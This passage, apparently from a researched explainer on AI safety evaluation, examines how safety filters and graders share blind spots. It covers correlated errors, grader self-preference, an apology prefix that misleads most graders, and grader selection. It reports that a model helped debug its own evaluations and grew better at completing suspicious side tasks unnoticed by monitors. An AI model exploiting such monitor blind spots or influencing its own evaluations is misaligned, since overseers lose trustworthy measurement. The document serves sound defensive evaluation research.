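Reading internal states can also make a filter less like other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the scores of their probe and an external classifier than between the scores of two external classifiers. The auditor should therefore look for overlap between the grader's base model and the model that the probe reads. This requires the developer to record the probe's score for every test response, since nobody can run the probe on stored text without the main model.

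### Training labels from the same teacher

Developers often use one model, the teacher, to label training examples for another. If the teacher labels some kind of harmful text as safe, models trained on those labels learn to do the same, even if they started from unrelated base models. A filter and a grader with the same teacher can therefore both miss that kind of text.

Cunningham and colleagues trained their experimental probe on probabilities of harm from a classifier that they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations the probe read. An evaluator who wanted to test this probe with a grader from outside the Sonnet 4 family would therefore have to check that classifier as well as the probe. The team also tried the original labels from its synthetic data and got similar performance. However, they compared overall error rates, and two probes with the same rate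 can miss different kinds of harmful input.

The documentation for a training dataset should name the model that labelled it, and the auditor must check both lists for that name. This check would quickly find GPT-4, which labelled some of WildGuard's training data and later graded its results. To test whether a labelling model passed on a blind spot, the auditor can have people pick out the harmful texts from a sample the model labelled safe, then run those texts through both models trained on its labels.

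### The same policy text

A filter and a grader that apply the same policy will both judge an output safe if the policy permits it, even if their weights and training data are unrelated. The same is true of human graders who work from that policy.

Anthropic's policy on software vulnerabilities is an example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Programmers need this to repair their own software, but attackers can use it to find a way into someone else's. A grader that applies Anthropic's policy would label answers that help find vulnerabilities safe, while a grader with a stricter policy would label some of them harmful.

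Sharing a policy is appropriate when the evaluation tests whether a filter enforces the developer's rules. It also makes filters easier to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as Opus 5's, so one grader using that policy can assess both. Testing whether the policy itself permits something dangerous requires an outside standard. An auditor can compare the policy's categories with another developer's, or ask specialists to judge outputs before they read the policy.

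### The same prompts

If an evaluation reuses prompts from the filter's training data, the filter will probably perform better on them than on new ones. Paraphrases of training prompts can have the same effect, and they are harder to find than exact copies.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into classifier training. This kept each tester's favourite tricks and phrases, as well as the exact prompts, from appearing in both the training and test data. A smaller overlap remained because the team used the same exchanges to choose the best weighting for each pair of classifiers and to measure the pair's performance. For the probe and the external classifier, equal weights did almost as well, so the choice of weighting probably made little difference to that pair's results.

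Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts for training, setting thresholds and testing. The ordinary traffic they used for training also came from a different Google product than the ordinary traffic they used for the other two steps. But two of their test sets are modified versions of prompts that cybersecurity experts had labelled as attacks. If an expert labels a harmless prompt as an attack, the mistake can carry over to its modified versions. The researchers suspect that such errors explain some of the poor results. For one of the two sets, an automated rater checked that the responses were harmful.

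The NVIDIA harness pairs its judges with particular prompts. WildGuard grades responses to prompts from WildGuardMix, which its developers built to train and test it. It may be more accurate on these prompts than on prompts from a product's users, so its published accuracy could overstate its accuracy in other evaluations. An auditor can search for near-duplicates between the training and test prompts, then write new prompts on the same topics and see whether the miss rate rises.

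### The same test code and analysis tools

The loosest overlap is shared code outside any classifier. If the product and the evaluation use the same code to prepare text for a classifier, a bug that cuts off the end of long answers will hide the same passages from both the filter and the grader. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could defeat even a good classifier. Separate test code avoids sharing such a bug, but it can also bypass the product's code and miss the bug, so someone has to test the complete product too.

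Small decisions in the code also affect the result. An error message in the NVIDIA documentation shows that the safety rate is the number of safe labels divided by the number of all labels, including errors. This is the cautious choice, because a response that the judge failed to score lowers the rate. The harness also requires users to remove a model's reasoning text and grade only the final answer, so if a product displays the reasoning, part of what its users read is not graded.

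People who write test code increasingly use the models they are testing to help them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026, section 1.2.4.4) disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the systems that measure its capabilities.

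Anthropic thought the risk was not significant in this case because it believed its standard training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Critics object that this reasoning is partly circular, because the lack of evidence comes in part from evaluations that the model helped to debug. Anthropic's confidence in its training methods also probably comes in part from evaluations of earlier models.

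The circularity is only partial, because the system card also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, and an outside group that runs its own code doesn't depend on Anthropic's. However, the card also reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. This ability doesn't show that the model would use it against its developer, but it makes a lack of evidence that it has done so somewhat less reassuring.

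Anthropic's reasons also cover only deliberate interference. A model that isn't trying to interfere can still write a faulty script that counts harmful outputs as safe. Anthropic warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and promised to monitor the problem and develop mitigations. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review of the system card, thezvi agreed with the release but argued more generally that Anthropic's process for assessing its models "is breaking down".

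An auditor can fairly easily trace this kind of overlap if the developer keeps good records. The change history of the test code should show which changes a model wrote and who reviewed them. The auditor can also insert known harmful outputs and check that the final count includes them, or have someone write a second script from scratch and run it on a sample. Written assessments need the same attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may catch weak arguments, but it doesn't count as an outside opinion.

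### The lists for three developers

Published descriptions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover only part of the two lists. Each row below draws on the source it names, and the developer may have disclosed more elsewhere. The OpenAI row comes from Cunningham and colleagues' summary of two of the company's 2025 system cards, and newer OpenAI models may have different filters.

| System and source | Filter | Grader | Source of ground truth | Still to find out |
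|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues | Probe on Sonnet 4.5, plus a classifier made from Haiku 4.5 | Language models with a rubric for each question | Rubrics made from answers by models without safeguards | Which models wrote the rubrics and graded the answers |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Help Net Security | Classifiers for cybersecurity and biology | Not named for the filters | Not given for the filters | What supports the claim that the filters are as robust as before |
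| OpenAI's 2025 systems, Cunningham and colleagues | Fast topic classifier, then a more expensive classifier if needed | Not named | Not given | Base models, training labels and policy of both classifiers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues | Probe on Gemini, plus a Gemini model with instructions | Comparison with stored labels, and an automated rater for one test set | Mainly cybersecurity experts' labels on short prompts | Whether the deployed probe and thresholds are the ones tested |

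Google's ground truth is the most clearly separate from its filter, because people with relevant expertise labelled many of the prompts. Those labels can be used to measure how well the filter recognises harmful requests, but someone would still have to grade the answers that get through.

In Anthropic's tests of its Sonnet 4.5 filters, language models both wrote the rubrics and graded the answers. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer earned at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards. Using a rubric may reduce the grader's overlap with the filter, but a rubric made from a model's answers can easily leave out dangerous details missing from those answers. Cunningham and colleagues don't name the models that wrote the answers, rubrics and grades, but if all of them were Claude models, they and the filter could miss the same details.

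OpenAI's design has the same weak point as a probe that screens all traffic. For GPT-5, the fast classifier only determines whether content is related to biology. If it misclassifies a dangerous exchange as unrelated, the stronger classifier never receives it. The auditor therefore needs to know the lineage of the fast classifier as much as that of the stronger one.

Some of Anthropic's evaluations avoid much of the problem by removing safeguards. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive safeguards, and tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Without a filter, the harmful outputs that the grader recognises best remain in the results, so a blind spot common to both hides a smaller fraction of the harmful outputs. However, the results then describe only the model, without its filter.

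Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer filter blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The drop was about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Fewer blocks can mean fewer false alarms, more misses or both. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. To confirm this, an auditor would want the exchanges that Fable 5.1's filters would have blocked but Fable 5.2's let through. If the model that labelled these exchanges safe shares a base model or training labels with the new filters, its labels are weak evidence that the exchanges are harmless.

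## How often related models make the same mistakes

Researchers have compared hundreds of language models, mostly on multiple-choice exams, to find out how often related models make the same mistakes. The exams have answer keys, and public leaderboards store each model's answer to every question, so anyone can check which models get the same questions wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure, error consistency, that removes this chance agreement:

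$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

Unlike error consistency, the team's own measure, CAPA, counts two wrong models as agreeing only if they choose the same wrong option, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of just the top choice. With two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so an auditor can calculate it for a filter and a grader on a set of harmful texts. In the earlier example, each missed 10% of the texts and both missed the same 5.5%. They agree on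 91% of the texts, compared with 82% expected by chance, so CAPA is (0.91 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) = 0.5. This equals the correlation in that example, as it always does when the two miss rates are equal.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and switching to a different architecture didn't seem enough to remove it. All 130 models are far behind today's best, so the finding needs newer evidence.

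### What a shared developer or architecture adds

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among each question's three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

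They then estimated how much each thing that two models have in common adds to this agreement, in percentage points:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different companies | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

When two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same company or share an architecture, but even unrelated models agree far more than random choice would predict. On HELM, high accuracy in both models raises agreement six times as much as a shared company does. The estimate for architecture may understate the effect of a shared base model, because two models can have the same architecture without starting from the same weights. In one pair of Llama models, the vision model extended a closely related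 text model, and the two gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, matched even more closely, giving the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, so an auditor who relied on the developers' documentation would have listed them as unrelated.

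Comparing agreement with random choice can overstate how similar two models are, because almost every model picks the same wrong answer on some questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares a pair's agreement with how often other models, when wrong on the same question, pick the same answer. By that standard, some of the 60% on HELM probably reflects the questions and not any special similarity within the pair. Whatever the cause, a text that both the filter and the grader misjudge goes uncounted in a safety evaluation. But if almost any model would misjudge it, replacing the grader with one from another company won't help much.

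### Graders that favour related models

A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades, and it will then mark those wrong answers correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key itself was wrong.

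Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each tested model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the grader. The grader received only the free-text answers and judged, without a key, whether each was right. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, while that model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice test. It marked 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B correct, while that model had scored 51%.

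Across all pairs, a grader's scores and its similarity to the tested model had an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble the graders more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. The experiment can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because testing that would require making a model less similar to the grader without changing how good it is, and nobody has a reliable way to do this.

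The same difficulty affects research on self-preference, the tendency of a grader to rate its own answers too highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews this research and notes that a simple comparison of scores can mix bias with real differences in quality. A grader may give its own family the best marks because that family wrote the best answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing how a grader ranks its own answer with how a panel of outside graders ranks the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did, including graders whose answers seldom came first. Graders favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the graders must mostly have been responding to the text. An evaluator who uses a different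 model from the same company as the grader, or who hides the models' names, may therefore still get biased rankings.

Graders that work with images as well as text show a similar pattern. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested, though little in GPT-4o. When one model built on Qwen graded another, it favoured that model in 9 of the 12 pairings.

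Models can also be related through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied cases where one model writes training data for a student model and a related model later grades the student. The data-writing model and the grader could be the same model, one could descend from the other, or both could belong to the same family. In experiments across several models and benchmarks, graders favoured students trained on data from related models.

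These studies measure favouritism in rankings and scores, not whether graders miss unsafe content from related models. A grader may favour a related model's writing and still recognise bomb-making instructions in it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that a conflict of interest arises when a model family grades safety-filtered versions of itself. That concern is reasonable, but studies would need to look at graders' safety verdicts to show how serious it is.

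### Self-grading on safety

In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 800 difficult responses that experts had labelled safe or unsafe. When each model graded its own responses, its miss rate was at least 11.4% higher than that of RADAR, the team's grading method. They interpret this as evidence of self-evaluation bias. But RADAR is a structured debate among all four models, and its accuracy on the whole set (97.4%) was higher than any single grader's. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of self-grading from the effect of the debate.

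Accuracy figures elsewhere in the same paper allow a fairer comparison, between each model's grading of its own responses and the other three models' grading of those responses:

| Responses written by | Accuracy when the model grades itself | Average accuracy of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 82.8% |
| Grok-3 | 84.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 84.8% |

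GPT-5 and Grok-3 did worse than the others on their own responses, while Llama and DeepSeek did slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from a different company, was less accurate on GPT-5's responses than GPT-5 itself, at 66.5%. Accuracy also counts false alarms, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the miss rate is higher. The results suggest the bias is less uniform than Chen and colleagues claim.

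Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 3,000 messages to simulated users in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Each model then graded all the messages for psychological safety on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini scored its own messages an average of 0.99 points higher than the other two graders did. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude each scored their own messages an average of 0.12 points lower than the other graders did.

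The Keemans conclude that only Gemini favours itself, but Gemini was also the most lenient grader overall. Its grades across all messages averaged 4.56, which is 0.70 above the average of the other two graders, so general leniency accounts for most of the 0.99 gap on its own messages. The same adjustment changes the result for Claude, whose grades averaged 0.64 below the other two across all messages but only 0.12 below them on its own. Relative to its usual strictness, Claude graded its own messages 0.52 higher, compared with 0.29 for Gemini. This may not be favouritism, because if Claude's messages were clearly good, even a strict grader would have found little to object to.

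All three graders also gave high marks for empathy to warm but hollow replies that a psychologist scored 1 or 2, although their instructions were to limit the score for performative warmth. The Keemans suspect that all three developers trained their models to please users, which would lead the models to mistake flattery for empathy. In one conversation, a user in crisis was holding blades, and the assistant stayed warm but offered no resources and didn't involve the parent who was present. The three graders gave it an average empathy score above 4.

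The Keemans use these results to promote their own grader, also called aipsy-judge, which gives them a reason to emphasise its competitors' failures. The human ratings came from one psychologist, who works for their company and helped design the scoring. They acknowledge that their grader was bound to beat each individual frontier model, because they used that psychologist's judgement to build the target it had to match.

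There is also evidence against a strong family effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used leading models as graders and tested some of the same models. It found no strong tendency for graders to report fewer failures for models from their own family than for other models. Changing the grader also made little difference to how the tested models compared.

### Testing an inference from lineage

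When a grader reports little harm from a related model, an auditor can check whether the grader is biased towards that model by comparing its labels with those of other graders. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) used several graders to label responses to the same jailbreak prompts. The graders included Llama Guard, which Meta made from Llama 2, and the tested models included Llama 2. Llama Guard labelled 10.5% of Llama 2's responses as harmful, while GPT-4 labelled 13.2% of them as harmful.

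Llama Guard reported less harm than GPT-4 for every model, however, so a lower figure for Llama 2 means nothing by itself. If Llama Guard went easy on its relative, the ratio between the two graders' figures should be unusually low for Llama 2:

| Tested model | Llama Guard | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama Guard ÷ GPT-4 | Llama Guard ÷ Claude 3 | GPT-4 ÷ Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.5% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
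| ChatGPT | 14.9% | 16.2% | 29.8% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| InternLM2 | 30.3% | 32.4% | 45.1% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| ChatGLM3 | 34.8% | 36.4% | 55.2% | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen1.5 | 37.9% | 49.1% | 59.8% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 61.3% | 70.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

Compared with GPT-4, Llama Guard was more lenient towards Mistral and Qwen1.5 than towards Llama 2. Compared with Claude 3, its ratio is easily the lowest for Llama 2, but this probably isn't favouritism, because GPT-4 has no Llama ancestry and its ratio to Claude 3 is also lowest for Llama 2. More likely, Claude 3 objected to many borderline responses that the others accepted, and such responses made up a large part of what a cautious model like Llama 2 got wrong.

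ChatGPT was also a grader, and it reported harm in 38.7% of its own responses, more than any other grader did. The table has no human labels for the responses, so these results can't rule out that Llama Guard had a blind spot for Llama 2. To establish favouritism, an auditor would need those labels, or at least several unrelated graders whose results all differed from Llama Guard's in the same direction.

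Mou and colleagues also used Llama Guard to select some of the prompts, discarding those it labelled safe. A harmful request that Llama Guard mislabelled as safe could therefore drop out of the test before any model answered it.

### Why separate origin isn't enough

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested whether graders from different companies fail on different cases, as evaluators often assume. The graders, which included current frontier models (the most capable ones from the large developers), had to choose the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier graders from different companies and 0.40 between different Gemini graders, so choosing another company brought no more independence than choosing another Gemini model. The correlation was only 0.07 between frontier graders and open-weight ones,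 whose weights anyone can download.

The study also tested the six frontier graders on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training. They agreed with the human labels only 68% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.41. Graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared more errors with one another than the Gemini graders did among themselves. Some of this overlap may come from incorrect human labels, because every grader that judges a mislabeled case correctly appears to make the same error.

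Models also share errors in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier research, on different questions, that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%.

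Software engineers met this problem long before language models existed. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but on 1,255 cases at least two failed together, and on a few cases as many as eight did. The failures coincided far more often than independent failures would have, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

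Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Applied to classifiers, it starts with the difficulty of a harmful text $x$, written $\theta(x)$, which is the probability that a classifier chosen at random from all those a developer might have built would miss it. Choose the filter and the grader separately in this way. Both miss that text with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all harmful texts gives

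$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If misses were independent, the chance that both classifiers miss a text would be the square of the mean miss rate. The variance in miss rate across texts adds to this chance unless every text is equally difficult. Two classifiers with completely separate origins can therefore still share many misses, because some texts are harder than others.

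Suppose that 10% of harmful texts are hard to detect, and that a filter and a grader each miss a hard text with probability 0.82 and any other harmful text with probability 0.02. Each then has an average miss rate of 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 10%. The probability that both miss a text is 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.76%, so the grader misses about 68% of the harmful texts that the filter misses. Out of 1,000 harmful responses, the filter lets 100 through and the grader finds 32 of them. If their misses had been independent, the grader would have found 90.

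Improving both classifiers can make the overlap worse. If they catch every easy text but do no better on the hard ones, the miss rate falls from 10% to 8.2% and the conditional miss rate rises to 82%. The filter now lets through 82 harmful responses instead of 100, and the grader finds about 15 of these instead of 32. Measured harm therefore falls by more than half, although real harm falls by less than a fifth.

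This could be one reason why accurate models have more similar errors. It probably isn't the whole reason, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions. The formula also assumes that the filter and the grader come from the same population of possible classifiers. If they work in different ways, each has its own difficulty for every text, $\theta_F$ and $\theta_G$, and the covariance of the two replaces the variance:

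$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_F]\,E[\theta_G] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_F, \theta_G)$$

The covariance between two classifiers' errors gets smaller only when the texts that are hard for one are easier for the other. Using classifiers from different companies doesn't reduce it by itself.

### An apology that looks safe

A phrase that usually accompanies safe answers can make a text hard for many models to judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took responses to 576 safety-related prompts and began each with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't answer, leaving the rest unchanged. One altered response apologised and then supplied the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Eleven models then compared each altered response with the original and judged which was safer, or whether they were equally safe.

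The correct verdict was always a tie, but nine of the eleven graders preferred the version with the apology. These nine came from four of the five model families in the study. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 means always choosing the apology, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, Claude 3 Haiku 67, Llama 3 70B 66 and Mistral Large 39. The exceptions were two Command R models, one of which strongly preferred the version without the apology, while the other, Command R Plus, was nearly neutral. Both authors work for Cohere, which makes Command R, so an outside replication of the Command R result would be useful.

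The effect was smaller when the graders compared responses from two different models, as they would in a real evaluation. Adding the apology to one model's responses raised that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Combining the votes of several graders also reduced the effect without eliminating it.

Other superficial changes affected the graders less consistently. Swapping the order of the two responses changed many verdicts, but some graders favoured whichever came first and others whichever came second. This bias adds errors without making all graders miss the same texts. The apology is more worrying because it pushed most graders in the same direction. A filter trained on many polite refusals labelled safe could have the same weakness, and an apologetic harmful answer would then pass both the filter and the grader. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested general models from 2024,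 not deployed filters, so it is still unclear whether this happens in a current product.

### From exam questions to filtered outputs

Most of these studies measure wrong exam answers or preferences between two responses. The experiments with safety verdicts, such as RADAR and aipsy-judge, graded responses without first passing them through a separate filter. So none of these numbers is a conditional miss rate for a real product.

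The correlations still give a rough idea of how much shared errors might matter. Suppose that a filter and a grader each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and that their misses correlate as strongly as the errors on RewardBench did. If the two were frontier models from different companies, the grader would miss about 48% of the harmful outputs that the filter missed. If one were a frontier model and the other an open-weight model, it would miss about 16%.

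Shared mistakes could be more common in practice than in these studies, because attackers rewrite their requests until something passes the filter, which selects for the texts that are hardest for models to classify. They could also be less common, because many filters are small classifiers or probes that work quite differently from the large models studied.

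## Choosing a grader that fails differently from the filter

If a system includes a filter, the grader with the lower overall miss rate may find fewer of the harmful outputs that reach users. Suppose again that 1,000 responses are harmful and the filter lets 100 through. Grader A misses 10% of all harmful responses but 55% of those that got past the filter. Grader B misses 20% overall and 30% of those that got past the filter, so it finds 70 of the 100 harmful responses that reach users, while Grader A finds 45.

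| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of all 1,000 harmful responses | 900 | 800 |
| Caught, of the 900 that the filter blocked | 855 | 730 |
| Caught, of the 100 that got past the filter | 45 | 70 |

Grader B looks weaker because it misses 170 responses that the filter blocks anyway. Those misses don't affect the result when the evaluator tests the filtered product. The evaluator could also run both graders and count a response as harmful if either flags it. That would catch at least 70 of the 100 and possibly all of them, but it would also include both graders' false alarms.

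Evaluators rarely know in advance how often a grader will miss what the filter missed, so they have to choose based on how differently the grader works from the filter. Observed outcomes usually differ most, followed by expert labels, a model from a different family, a panel of models, and finally a model from the filter's own family with a different prompt. Cost tends to fall in the same order, except that a panel costs more than a single model.

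### Observed outcomes

Sometimes the evaluator can check what happened instead of judging a text. To test whether an attacker can trick an agent into emailing a password to a stranger, the evaluator can set up a dummy mailbox and see whether the password arrives. To test whether a model writes working attack code, the evaluator can run the code against a practice machine. Polite or disguised wording doesn't affect a check of whether the password arrived. Xiao's experiment with the harmless sum worked this way.

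The main drawback of checking outcomes is that every task needs a realistic environment. Outcome checks also don't work for hate speech, where the text itself is the harm, or for nerve agent recipes, since nobody will make a nerve agent to test one. They can also miss near failures. If an agent tries to send the password but mistypes the address, the test counts the agent as safe because the mailbox stays empty. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, deals with this by recording both how often an attacker diverts the agent from the user's task and how often the attacker gets the intended result (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026).

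For agents and code, observed outcomes are the right choice whenever someone can afford to build the environment.

### Expert human labels

When the harm is in the text, a specialist may recognise what both the filter and an ordinary annotator would miss. MLCommons commissioned a Stanford mental-health lab to label chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm for its AILuminate benchmark. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), psychiatric expertise can reveal unacceptable responses that the average annotator may miss.

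Human experts are also needed in languages that models handle less well. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Model graders disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A filter built from similar models could easily have the same weakness.

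Expert time is scarce, however, even for a large consortium. For its 2026 jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons collected human labels for 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues also report that trained annotators, like automated graders, find responses to jailbreaks harder to assess than responses to plain prompts, particularly when the response is in code or wrapped in a story. With a limited budget, expert labels are best used for the most dangerous subjects and for languages where models are unreliable.

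### A model of other lineage

A model is usually the only practical grader for thousands of responses. Its base model and training labels should differ from the filter's, but choosing a model from another company isn't enough, because frontier graders from different companies share many errors. On RewardBench, frontier graders shared far fewer errors with open-weight ones. A grader that works in a completely different way may do even better.

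Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives enough data to calculate a conditional miss rate for such a pair. AgentTrust is a filter for AI agents that compares each command with 170 hand-written rules before the command runs. Yang, an independent researcher, also tested a version in which a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged every action that the rules hadn't blocked. One test set contained 344 dangerous actions:

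| | Share of dangerous actions missed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6.4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 1.7% | 6 |
| Rules, then DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3% | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3 caught about 21 of the 22 dangerous actions that the rules let through, so it missed roughly 5% of them. One shared miss is too few to tell whether the two fail independently, but they clearly don't fail on all the same cases.

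An evaluator who went by overall accuracy would have rejected DeepSeek-V3. It gave the right verdict on 85.1% of all actions, compared with 95.4% for the rules, because a correct verdict also required choosing correctly between allowing, warning and blocking. Adding it to the rules lowered accuracy to 90.5% and raised the share of safe actions that received a warning or a block from 2.1% to 4.8%.

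These figures come from Yang's tests of their own product. If Yang doesn't recognise a kind of command as dangerous, the rules and the test will probably both miss it. Yang calls this problem "self-refereeing" and took several measures against it. Yang excluded from the product four rules that recognise invented attack sites such as evil.com, which appear in the tests but not in real life. This lowered accuracy on an initial set of 300 scenarios from 97% to 95%. Yang then froze the rules, wrote 630 new scenarios about tools that the first 300 had left out, and published all the scenarios and labels so that others could dispute them.

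The new scenarios lost much of their value as a test when Yang used them to improve the rules. Whenever a scenario exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang acknowledges that the results therefore don't show how AgentTrust would handle unseen attacks. The 22 misses are those that remained after these repairs, so DeepSeek-V3 might catch a different share of the rules' misses on new scenarios. Having an outsider write and label the test would have been a simpler safeguard.

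### Why a panel may not help

A panel that combines the verdicts of several models should cancel out errors peculiar to one model and prevent any single developer's model from deciding the result. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, averages the scores of models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. It reports that the average correlated with human scores at 0.962, higher than any of the three models alone. But each model alone ranked the tested systems in much the same order, and the paper concludes that any of them could replace the panel. A ranking can be correct even if all three graders miss the same harmful outputs.

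Voting removes errors only if the voting models make them on different texts, but some texts are hard for almost every model. In the earlier example, every classifier misses 82% of the hardest tenth of harmful texts and 2% of the rest, so the filter lets 100 of 1,000 harmful responses through. The table shows how many of those 100 a grader would find, compared with a case where each classifier independently misses 10% of harmful texts.

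| Grader | Found if misses are independent | Found if some texts are hard for all |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 90 | 32 |
| Three models, majority vote | 97 | 25 |
| Three models, any one can flag | 100 | 55 |

On texts that are hard for all the models, a majority vote of three does worse than a single model. If each model misses a hard text 82% of the time, at least two of them miss it 91% of the time, so a model that catches it is usually outvoted. The panel does better than a single model on easy texts, but the filter has already caught nearly all of those. Compared with a single model, the panel has a slightly lower overall miss rate (9.3%, down from 10%) but a higher conditional miss rate (75%, up from 68%).

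Letting any one panel member flag a response recovers some of the loss, but it can triple the false alarms. Sending an expert the responses on which the members disagree is cheaper. The best addition to a panel of three frontier models is probably a small open-weight classifier, even if it is less accurate than a fourth frontier model.

### AILuminate's secret panel

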